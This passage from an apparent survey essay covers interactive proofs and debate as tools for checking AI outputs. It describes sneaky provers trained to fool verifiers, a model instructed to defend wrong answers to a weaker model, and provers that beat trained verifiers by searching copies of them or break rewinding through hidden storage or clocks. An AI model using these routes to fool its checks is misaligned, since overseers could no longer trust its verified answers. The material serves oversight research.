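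For example, let P(x) = x² modulo 101, and let the program query P at 3 and 5. Then G(z) = 3 + 2z and F(z) = 9 + 12z + 4z². At u = 10, G is 23 and F is 529, which is 24 modulo 101 and matches P(23). If the prover gives a false answer to either question, its F is a different polynomial of degree at most 2, so it agrees with the true one at no more than two of the 101 points. One oracle call can therefore check all the answers, but only because the oracle can answer at points that aren't real questions, which a database with a trusted low-degree extension can do and a person can't.

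### Restoring the prover's state

Merkle trees are useful when the prover is a stranger on the internet. But a developer training a model controls the machine it runs on, and can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the state and ask another. In October 2026, Guan and colleagues based a new kind of proof system on this ability, the *rewindable interactive proof*.

In the test for a three-colouring, a prover that knows which edge the verifier picked can always answer "red" and "blue". If the verifier asks about one end, restores the prover's state and then asks about the other, each answer can depend only on the saved state and the point asked about. The answers the prover would give for all the points therefore form a fixed colouring, even if it never wrote one down. If the graph has no valid colouring, this one must give at least one edge the same colour at both ends.

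The same method works for any IOP. The prover computes each proof string but keeps it. For every proof query, the verifier restores the prover to its state just after fixing that string and asks for one symbol. The answer can't depend on any other query, so the soundness error is the same as the IOP's. The Merkle tree was needed only to stop the prover from adapting its answers, so this method needs no cryptography, and the result is a proof and not just an argument.

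Using two isolated provers instead would weaken the guarantee, because the second prover checks only one of the first prover's answers. If an IOP rejects false claims with probability 2/3 and makes 40 proof queries, the general bound for the two-prover version guarantees only a 1/60 probability of rejection.

For a robust computation, the prover's record contains the judge's answers and the value of every gate in the circuit. The prover encodes the record with an error-correcting code, and the IOP checks that the encoded string is close to the encoding of a consistent record with the claimed output. Only one record can be that close, so the prover can no longer change any of its answers. The verifier then picks about 1.8/ε oracle calls at random, recovers each question and answer from the encoded record with the prover's help, and asks the judge the questions. The verifier needs no separate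 checksums for the levels, because the record includes the steps that lead from earlier answers to later questions.

Guan and colleagues prove the following for a circuit with S gates, n input bits and m output bits, provided the circuit is ε-robust on the given input and its questions are short. Logarithmic factors are omitted except in the number of rounds.

- The honest prover always succeeds, and a cheating prover succeeds with probability at most 1/3. Repetition reduces this to any desired level.
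- The prover's time is proportional to n + m + S, plus a term of about 1/ε.
- The verifier's time is about n + m + 1/ε, after it has read the circuit once. It can reuse this preparation for other inputs.
- The verifier makes on the order of 1/ε oracle calls, and the number of rounds is logarithmic in n + m + S.

Unlike in the earlier proofs, the verifier's time does not grow with the circuit's depth or the number of questions, apart from logarithmic factors.

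### An experiment with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Their judge is a small classifier like the one in the 2018 debate proposal. It receives only six of an image's nonzero pixels and classifies the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Each question is whether the judge would choose a given digit from one such six-pixel view. The circuit queries the judge on many random views of one image and outputs whether more than half of the answers are yes.

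They used 50 images and between 2⁸ (256) and 2²⁶ (about 67 million) views. For each image and size, they ran the protocol once with a soundness error below 2⁻⁴⁰. The table gives medians. Its last two columns compare the verifier's and prover's times with the time needed to evaluate the circuit directly.

| Views | Verifier's oracle calls | Direct evaluation | Verifier | Prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
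| 2⁸ | 76 | 0.064 μs | 6,976× | 4,809× |
| 2¹⁴ | 75 | 3.73 μs | 172× | 237× |
| 2²⁰ | 76 | 238 μs | 3.97× | 64.8× |
| 2²² | 76 | 953 μs | 1.17× | 60.9× |
| 2²⁴ | 78 | 3.83 ms | 0.39× | 59.2× |
| 2²⁶ | 80 | 15.5 ms | 0.12× | 58.8× |

The median ε stayed between 0.30 and 0.32, so the verifier needed 74 to 80 oracle calls at every size. At the largest size, direct evaluation needed about 840,000 times as many. The verifier became faster than direct evaluation at about seven million views. At 67 million views it took 1.9 milliseconds, while the prover took 0.9 seconds, about 59 times as long as direct evaluation. Each fourfold increase in the number of views raised the verifier's time by 10% to 30%. For much larger circuits, the verifier's time should come closer to growing with the square root of the circuit's size, because the implementation uses a simpler encoding than the theorem does.

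The timings make the protocol look worse than it would with a real judge. Guan and colleagues computed the classifier's answers in advance, so each oracle call was a table lookup, and direct evaluation took about 0.23 nanoseconds per view. At one minute per answer, a person would need 128 years of non-stop work to give 67 million answers, but only 80 minutes to give 80.

But the experiment provides little evidence about whether real tasks are robust. Guan and colleagues chose the first 50 images for which the circuit with 256 views recognized the digit and was at least 1/8-robust. They calculated ε for the larger circuits from all the answers, up to 67 million, which a real verifier wouldn't have. They also point out that a verifier could estimate a simple majority by sampling, without a prover. If 80% of the answers are yes, about 130 random views would be enough to identify the majority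 with an error probability of 2⁻⁴¹. The protocol is useful only if the program does something more complicated with the answers, or uses them to choose later questions.

The second experiment, which has no judge, compares the method with Flock, a SNARG that proves batches of BLAKE3 hash computations. Guan and colleagues kept Flock's IOP but restored the prover's state instead of using Merkle trees and hashed challenges. This made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. For the largest batch, about a million hashes, proving time fell from 19.8 to 10.6 seconds.

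Part of the gain comes from not hashing the proof strings and from finishing the encoding only for the rows that the verifier reads. The rest comes from a lower security level, which also allows a smaller field. The lower level is enough because the prover can't retry in private. But anyone can check Flock's proof later, whereas restoring the prover's state convinces only someone who trusts whoever controlled the machine. The measurements also leave out the work of saving and restoring. With a large AI model, the verifier has to restore the model by copying its state before every proof query.

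### Memory that survives

Guan and colleagues stress that soundness fails if the prover can use storage that the verifier doesn't restore. In the colouring test, the prover could write its first answer to a file, read the file after the verifier restores the prover's state, and choose a different colour. Even a clock would be enough, because a prover that can tell the second question from the first can answer "red" to one and "blue" to the other without remembering anything.

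The saved state must therefore include the model's context, files and random numbers, and the verifier must block outside connections and anything that reveals how much time has passed. A developer can do this for a model in training. However, modern agents often have access to the internet and to each other, and the developer would need to save and isolate their tools in the same way. An outside inspector can't do this on a company's computers without trusted hardware, which may be open to tampering.

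### Which judgements are robust?

The legal contract task that Chen and colleagues use to motivate their work isn't robust. If one of the contract's 10,000 sentences is bad, changing a single answer is enough to make the contract look acceptable, so ε is below 1/10,000.

They suggest that redundancy, such as rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer from several people, could make many tasks robust. This doesn't help with the contract. If nine people judge each sentence, there are 90,000 answers, and changing five of them reverses the verdict on a sentence. That is one answer in 18,000, an even smaller fraction than before. Redundancy helps against people's random mistakes, but a cheating prover can concentrate its false answers on one sentence.

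Broader questions don't help either. Suppose a program relies only on people's answers and must reject a contract with one bad sentence. Making a good sentence bad changes only the answers to questions that cover it. To be ε-robust, the program therefore needs more than a fraction ε of its questions to cover each sentence. The average question must then cover more than a fraction ε of the contract, so a person who answers 1/ε questions reads about as much text as there is in the whole contract.

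Guan and colleagues give another example, in which a model reads hundreds of pages of company records and decides which laws the company has broken. This may not be robust either, since a single email can prove a violation.

Robustness is more plausible for overall judgements, such as whether most of a chatbot's answers are polite. The verifier doesn't need to know ε beforehand in such cases. If the prover shows that 80% of the recorded answers are yes, and spot checks show that fewer than 30% of the records are wrong, then more than half of the true answers are yes. But simple sampling is usually enough for a question like this. The protocols are most useful for robust tasks with several stages. Chen and colleagues leave open which real oversight tasks meet their assumption.

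The verifier also needs a description of the computation. For the contract, this could be a short program that makes a query about each sentence in turn. Nobody knows how to write such a program to decide whether a research plan is promising. Chen and colleagues list such tasks, which we don't know how to do ourselves, as an open problem.

Both protocols also let the honest prover consult the judge without limit, but in practice an AI model would have to predict most of the answers. If its predictions are right 99% of the time, it has only a 45% chance of passing all 80 spot checks. The verifier could instead accept if at most 10% of the sampled answers are wrong. With ε = 0.3, about 245 samples would keep the error below 2⁻⁴¹, and an honest model would almost always pass. Because of robustness, the model's few mistakes don't change the output.

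### Signed answers

Chiesa and colleagues remove the need for robustness by having the judge sign every answer. A digital signature covers both the question and the answer, and anyone with the judge's public key can check it. The prover collects the signed answers and proves that it has a record in which the program accepts and every signature is valid. Checking such a record is an ordinary computation, so the prover can use a succinct argument. The verifier makes no oracle calls, and the method works even when a single answer decides the result.

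Unlike spot checks, signatures don't reduce the amount of human judgement needed. A person has to answer and sign all 10,000 questions about the contract, because the prover can't replace a signature with a prediction. The proof does save work for everyone who checks the result later. Signatures are better suited to a database, a laboratory instrument or a model in trusted hardware, which can answer many questions with little extra work. The verifier still has to trust whoever or whatever signs the answers.

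Signatures can also keep the data secret. Suppose a company claims that a secret molecule passes certain laboratory tests. Without signatures, a verifier who doubts a result has to order the test itself, which requires having the molecule. Chiesa and colleagues proved a formal version of this limit. For some computations that consult a random oracle, no protocol can convince the verifier without letting it learn a valid secret, even if the verifier can run for as long as the computation itself. Adding an opponent, as in debate, doesn't help. With signed test results, the company can prove that the molecule passed without revealing it, assuming only that collisions in the hash function are hard to find.

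### Proofs that grow with a conversation

People use AI systems over long periods, and each new message adds more computation. An *incrementally verifiable computation* keeps a short proof of everything done so far and updates it after every step, without going back over the earlier steps. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) extends this to computations that consult a judge. Its security proofs assume that Learning with Errors, a well-studied lattice problem, is hard.

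For robust computations, the verifier has a secret key that determines which answers it will check. The prover can update the proof without the key but can't tell which answers will be checked. The verifier makes on the order of λ/ε oracle calls, where λ sets the security level. The length of the proof grows logarithmically with the running time and also depends on the program's memory and on 1/ε.

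An example shows why the secrecy matters. Suppose a program outputs the majority of a million answers, all of which are yes, and a verifier that makes no random choices accepts a proof after asking 1,000 of the questions. If the judge's other 999,000 answers were no, the verifier would get the same proof and the same answers, so it would still accept, even though the claim would be false by a wide margin. Goldwasser and Kalai extend this idea to show that robustness alone can't give non-interactive proofs that anyone can check, however long the proofs are, if the verifier is deterministic, asks only a small share of the questions, and uses public parameters much shorter than the input.

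Even if the final output is robust, the intermediate results also may not be. After half a million answers, a program that computes a majority might have counted 312,045 yeses. A single wrong answer makes this count wrong, even if it doesn't change the final majority. The proof for robust computations therefore guarantees that an intermediate state is correct only if a large share of the answers would have to be wrong to change it.

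These restrictions disappear if the oracle signs its answers. Goldwasser and Kalai then obtain updatable proofs that anyone can check without a secret key, an oracle call or a robustness assumption. A database that changes over time can include a version number in each signed question, so an old answer can't pass as a current one.

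## Can AI models be trained to prove their own answers?

In most of these protocols, the honest prover is an ordinary program. GKR's prover, for example, runs the circuit and adds up the terms the protocol prescribes. A language model may reach a correct answer without being able to prove it, so it has to be trained to act as the honest prover.

### Guarantees for a single answer

If a model scores 90% on an algebra benchmark, a student can't tell from that score whether its answer to a particular question is right. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed *self-proving models*, which give an answer and then use an interactive proof to convince a fixed verifier that the answer is correct.

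The definition combines two guarantees. Soundness, a property of the verifier, means that for every question, every wrong answer and every prover, the verifier accepts with probability at most s. *Verifiability*, a property of the model, is the probability β that the model answers a question drawn from a given distribution and gets the verifier to accept that answer.

Completeness therefore holds only on average. A classical honest prover can prove every true claim, but a trained model will sometimes fail to prove a correct answer, leaving the user without it. The verifier accepts wrong answers on at most a fraction s of the questions, so the model is right at least β − s of the time. However, a user who asks again after every rejection is more likely to end up with a wrong answer. If s is 1/1,000, the probability of accepting a wrong answer within twenty attempts at one question can be almost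 2%.

By this definition, a model that writes Lean proofs is self-proving, with Lean's kernel as the verifier. The definition covers any claim that has an interactive proof, but Chen and colleagues point out that training a model doesn't extend the range of such claims. If a computation consults a human judge, somebody first has to find a protocol for it.

### Learning from transcripts and from verdicts

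Amit and colleagues give two training methods. In *transcript learning*, the trainer collects conversations in which the verifier accepted and trains the model to reproduce the prover's side. The verifier accepts whenever the model reproduces such a conversation exactly, so making exact reproduction more likely raises a lower bound on verifiability.

The transcripts can come from an efficient honest prover, if one exists. Otherwise, the trainer may be able to work backwards from a proof to a question. For example, factoring p − 1 for a large prime p is generally hard, but the trainer can choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. But the model may then learn patterns specific to the procedure that generated the questions.

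The second method, *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, needs no transcripts. The model interacts with a simulated verifier. If the verifier accepts, training makes the model's messages in that conversation more likely. If it rejects, training changes nothing. On average, these updates move the model in the direction that increases verifiability fastest. But a model that succeeds once in a million attempts would get one update per million conversations, so Amit and colleagues suggest starting with transcript learning.

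They also prove that transcript learning reaches a verifiability of 1 − ε after a number of samples proportional to C²/ε², where C is the number of tokens the prover sends. Halving the length of the proofs would cut the number of samples to a quarter. The theorem assumes that the probability of reproducing the transcripts is a concave function of the model's parameters, which is false for neural networks in general. There is no such theorem for the second method.

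### Greatest common divisors

To test both methods, Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. The proof is a pair of integers. For 212 and 159, the model should answer 53 and give the pair 1 and −1, because 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. The verifier checks that this equation holds and that 53 divides both numbers.

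Both checks are necessary. The number 1 divides 212 and 159, but it isn't a combination of them, because every combination is a multiple of 53. The coefficients 2 and −2 give 106, which is a combination but doesn't divide 159. Only the greatest common divisor passes both checks, so the soundness error is zero.

The table gives the results on 1,000 pairs that were not in the training data.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
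|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then verdicts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain transcript learning, the model gave the correct answer almost every time but failed to prove it for nearly two pairs in five. The largest improvement came from adding the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to find the divisor, before each proof. The model also proved answers for pairs that need more steps than the training examples showed, so it did more than copy those steps. The single reinforcement learning run took a month and four days on one graphics card, whereas runs with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes each.

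The experiment shows that a model can learn to write proofs, but the extended Euclidean algorithm always finds the two numbers and takes little computation. The proof system also has only one message and no random challenges. There is little reason to train a network to do the finite-field arithmetic of sum-check, since a program can do it without errors. Training is more useful where no efficient program finds the proofs, as in mathematics.

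Reinforcement learning from automatic checks has since become very common, and *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) calls it the dominant recipe for training language models after their initial training on text. Amit and colleagues see it as an implementation of their second method. But many of these checks are much weaker than a sound verifier. An answer key works only for questions whose answers someone already knows, and a wrong program can pass a set of tests. Even a program verifier shows only that code meets its written specification. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL* therefore lets an audit of the finished code overrule the verifier.

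### When the verifier is a trained network

For many tasks, nobody can write a sound verifier, so researchers have tried training one. In 2021, Cem Anil, Guodong Zhang, Yuhuai Wu and Roger Grosse proposed *prover-verifier games* between two neural networks. The verifier gets a reward for correct verdicts, and the prover gets one whenever the verifier accepts, whether or not the claim is true. In suitable versions of the game, the two networks' strategies form a valid proof system if neither network can do better by changing its own strategy, but training may stop well short of that point.

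In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner and Chen (2024) applied the idea to school mathematics problems. They trained small verifiers to predict whether a solution is correct. "Helpful" provers learned to write correct solutions that the verifiers accept, while "sneaky" provers learned to write incorrect solutions that fool them. Over repeated rounds, the helpful provers became more accurate and the verifiers became harder to fool.

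OpenAI developed this training because optimizing a model only for correct answers can make its solutions harder to follow. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when they checked these highly optimized solutions. With this training, people became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions but worse at checking the sneaky prover's, so the method doesn't make them safer from a dishonest model.

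This training also makes models somewhat less accurate, a loss that researchers call the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes training one model only to solve problems and a second to translate its solutions into a form that a weaker system can check.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), by Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day, extends these games to conversations with one or more provers, including versions meant to have zero knowledge. They tested their protocols on telling graphs apart and finding bugs in code. The verifiers are also trained, so they can handle tasks for which nobody has written a proof system.

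A trained verifier lacks the soundness guarantee of an interactive proof. Suppose it wrongly accepts one flawed solution in a thousand. This probability is over solutions, and a prover can choose its solution, so the soundness error can be much higher than 1/1,000. If the prover writes 1,000 flawed solutions and tries them on its own copy of the verifier, it has about a 63% chance of finding one that passes. It can then submit that solution, and running the verifier again won't help. In Freivalds' test, the probability is over the verifier's coin flips, which the prover can't search through in advance. Training against sneaky provers shows only that those provers failed to fool the verifier.

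A middle position is possible in theory. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) defines a verifier that must accept no false reasoning on most problems from some distribution. The table compares this with the usual guarantees.

| Verifier | Problems covered | False proofs it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | All | Any, with high probability |
| "Trustable" learned | Most from a distribution | All |
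| Ordinary trained network | Most from a distribution | Most of the kinds it was tested on |

In the second row, the prover gains nothing by searching for a convincing false proof, except on the few problems where the verifier fails. The tradeoff is that the verifier may reject some correct reasoning. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies a verifier that keeps learning from corrections while the models it checks adapt to it. The results in both papers depend on assumptions about the set of rules from which the verifier is learned, and no one has shown that these assumptions hold for a large language model.

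Recent experiments show that stronger models vary greatly in how reliably they verify answers. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) had one language model defend an answer while another, with no special training for the task, questioned it. On 198 difficult science questions from the benchmark GPQA Diamond, they told Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 to defend a wrong answer against the smaller Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted 12 of the wrong answers. When they also told Sonnet that its opponent was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

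In other runs, the first model tried to answer correctly. The table shows how often the verifier accepted its first answer without any change.

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
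| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On the harder exam, a user couldn't usefully judge whether Sonnet was right from Haiku's acceptance. The stronger pair partly separated right answers from wrong ones, but still accepted more than a third of the wrong ones. Newer models may do better, but a false-acceptance rate measured on one set of questions and provers can't serve as a soundness error for another.

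### Checking a learned rule with less data

A self-proving model proves its answers one at a time, but a buyer may want to know whether a whole model is as good as its developer says. In 2021, Goldwasser, Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff introduced *PAC verification* ("probably approximately correct") for this purpose. The prover claims to have found nearly the best rule in some class, and the verifier should be able to check this with less data, or more easily obtained data, than it would need to learn the rule itself.

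A verifier can estimate how often a given rule is wrong from a random sample, but it is harder to check that no other rule in the class does much better. Suppose a bank predicts that a customer will repay a loan if their credit score is above some threshold. The prover proposes 600, which it says is wrong for 20% of customers, and claims that every threshold is wrong for at least 19%. As evidence, it claims that 19% of all customers score below 580 and repay, while another 19% score 580 or more and don't. Any threshold of 580 or more misclassifies the first group, and any lower threshold misclassifies the second. The verifier therefore needs to estimate only three percentages to check both of the prover's claims about error rates.

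Rules with a single threshold are already easy to learn. Learning a rule with d thresholds takes on the order of d examples, but later work reduced the number needed for verification to roughly √d. Goldwasser and colleagues also found a broad class of rules for which the prover must request labels at points it chooses, but the verifier needs only random examples. For another class, verification takes almost as many examples as learning. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) gives general tools for building such protocols with efficient provers and applies them to several classes of Boolean functions.

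Competing provers can reduce the need for data further. In *Refereed Learning* (2025), two provers, one of them honest, help a verifier choose the better of two models, and the verifier has to look up only one correct label.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) notes that a company can correctly prove how it computed a benchmark score and still mislead people through its choice of test data or metric. Unlike a cryptographic proof of inference, the paper's protocols prove statistical claims about the model, and they allow for the prover and the verifier getting different results on the same input. The honest prover needs relatively few evaluations, so the model's owner can produce the proof without training the model to do it. But all such guarantees are averages over the data the verifier samples from, so a rule that is right 99% of the time can still be wrong in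 a particular case.

### Does debate teach the right function?

The theory of debate shows who should win when both debaters already play well. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, ask whether training would teach debaters to play well. In their model, questions arrive one at a time. A Proposer gives a yes-or-no answer, a Responder argues against it, and a judge gives a verdict based on the arguments. The debaters know only which class of decision rules the judge's rule belongs to. They see the verdicts but never the true answers, and a verdict can be wrong if they argue badly. A *mistake* is a round in which the Proposer's answer is wrong.

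If the two debaters cooperate to learn the truth, an exact formula gives the fewest mistakes that a deterministic strategy can guarantee. Lechner and colleagues call this number the *debate learning dimension*. They calculate it by treating every possible sequence of debates as a tree and counting the mistakes under each hypothesis that still fits the verdicts.

They then argue that opposing debaters can fail. In one example, the question is the same in every round, and the Proposer can support its answer with a good argument or a bad one. After the good argument, the judge gives the true answer whatever the Responder says. After the bad one, the judge repeats the Responder's answer. If the Responder always agrees with the Proposer, and the Proposer happens to start with the wrong answer and the bad argument (probability 1/4), the Proposer wins every round and never learns that it is wrong.

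This Responder is useless, but it is optimal if one judges debaters by the number of rounds they lose in the worst case. Against a Proposer that always has the good argument, every Responder loses every round, so all Responders tie. Lechner and colleagues propose measuring *regret* instead, which doesn't count losses that the Responder couldn't have avoided. A Responder with no regret has to refute the Proposer whenever it can, and the expected number of mistakes in the example falls to at most 1.5. The argument correctly shows that worst-case losses are a poor criterion, but not that debate training fails in practice. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a Responder for beating the opponent it actually meets, so the Responder would soon learn to disagree, since that wins more rounds than agreeing.

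The next result is weaker than the paper's introduction suggests. According to the introduction, there are cases where adversarial debaters cannot learn but cooperating debaters can learn with a constant number of mistakes. The example has one special question, for which the judge always reveals the true answer. On each of infinitely many other questions, the Proposer has to guess which argument will work. New questions of this second kind can make any Proposer lose half the rounds. A Proposer that ignores the judge on the special question and guesses at random therefore has the best possible worst-case regret. If the special question comes up in every round, this Proposer is wrong half the time.

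But a Proposer that remembers the judge's answer to the special question has the same worst-case regret, and it gets that question wrong at most once. The proof therefore shows only that some optimal adversarial debaters fail to learn, which gives little reason to prefer cooperation. Cooperation would also be hard to train, because its goal is to minimize mistakes and the trainer can't reward this directly when the true answers never appear. And if two models could be trusted to pursue the truth together, there would be much less reason to make them compete.

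The result about unreliable judges is more worrying. If the debate learning dimension is d and k verdicts are wrong, then for some classes of judges every learner makes on the order of kd mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true labels, the number of extra mistakes is close to k when k is large.

The proof uses a question with 4d possible arguments. If the answer is yes, one of these arguments reveals it, and each debate can try two. When d = 10, the learner can try all 40 arguments in 20 debates. But if the judge overlooks the revealing argument the first 100 times, the learner has to keep trying all 40. Over 4,000 debates, it makes about 1,000 mistakes on average, although at most 100 verdicts, or 2.5%, are wrong. So few errors cause so many mistakes because they all fall on the revealing argument. Human judges may err in this way if an argument confuses everyone.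 Lechner and colleagues also give a randomized strategy with at most 16kd expected mistakes for cooperating debaters, so the dependence on kd is right up to a constant factor.

These bounds don't account for computing time. The optimal learner has to search an enormous tree of possible debates, whereas a neural network is trained by adjusting its weights. The dimension measures how much information the verdicts contain, but a trained model may extract far less of it.

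### When a person carries out the checks

In most of the theory, the human answers questions for a verifier that never makes a mistake. Zhang and colleagues instead treat the human as the verifier, who questions a language model and may make mistakes when checking. In their example, a conference organizer wants to know whether a schedule written by the model has any conflicts. The organizer lists all J requirements, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap. In each round, the organizer picks one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records.

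If the schedule has a conflict, a correctly executed check finds it with probability at least 1/J. If the organizer carries out a check correctly with probability at least c, whatever has happened before, a false claim passes one round with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c/J.

The organizer starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it by 1/q̄ after every passed check. It rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it once the score reaches 1/δ. When the claim is false, the score behaves like a gambler's money in a game that is fair at best. A gambler who starts with 1 reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20, so setting δ = 0.05 limits the chance of accepting a false claim to 5%. This limit holds for any strategy the model uses, even if the rounds aren't independent.

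The organizer accepts a true claim with probability at least the product, over all rounds, of the chance that the model answers adequately and the chance that the organizer checks correctly. If this product exceeds δ by a large enough margin and the verifier runs in polynomial time, the conversation is an interactive proof in the standard sense.

The theorems are correct, but their conditions are hard to meet. Take J = 100 and c = 0.9. Each passed check multiplies the score by only about 1.009, so reaching 20 takes 332 checks, but Zhang and colleagues assume a budget of 20 rounds. Even without that limit, the guaranteed chance of accepting a *correct* schedule would be at most 0.9³³², which is less than one in a quadrillion. The true chance could be much higher, since not every slip leads to a rejection, but the theorem doesn't show this. The organizer would do better to go through the whole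 list twice, which takes 200 checks and misses a conflict with probability at most 1%. Random checks are weak here because nobody has encoded the schedule to spread a single conflict across many places, as a PCP would.

Freivalds' test is a better fit, because each run catches an error half the time. Zhang and colleagues compare a person doing five runs of the test with a person multiplying the matrices directly, for the same total effort. They aim for at most 5% false acceptances and 10% false rejections. The five runs meet both targets, with bounds of 3.3% and 8.9%, while direct multiplication misses the target for false acceptances, with 6.2%. These figures come from an assumed formula for how mental load affects reliability. If direct multiplication is only half as demanding as they assumed, it meets both targets too.

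Neither example needs a conversation, because the organizer can look up the records without the model's help and anyone can run Freivalds' test on a finished matrix product. People often want to ask follow-up questions, and Zhang and colleagues allow this as long as each round has a fixed chance of being a random check from the complete list. The other questions can follow the person's suspicions, but only the random checks count towards the guarantee. Arguments about law or strategy usually have no complete list of checks to pick from.

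The study had no human participants. Zhang and colleagues suggest an experiment in which people review the same claims using one large check, small checks on fixed records, or small checks with evidence that the model supplies on request. This would show which method leads to the fewest errors on average, but the soundness theorem requires a value of c that holds after every possible conversation, including one in which the model arranges accurate records to be as confusing as possible.
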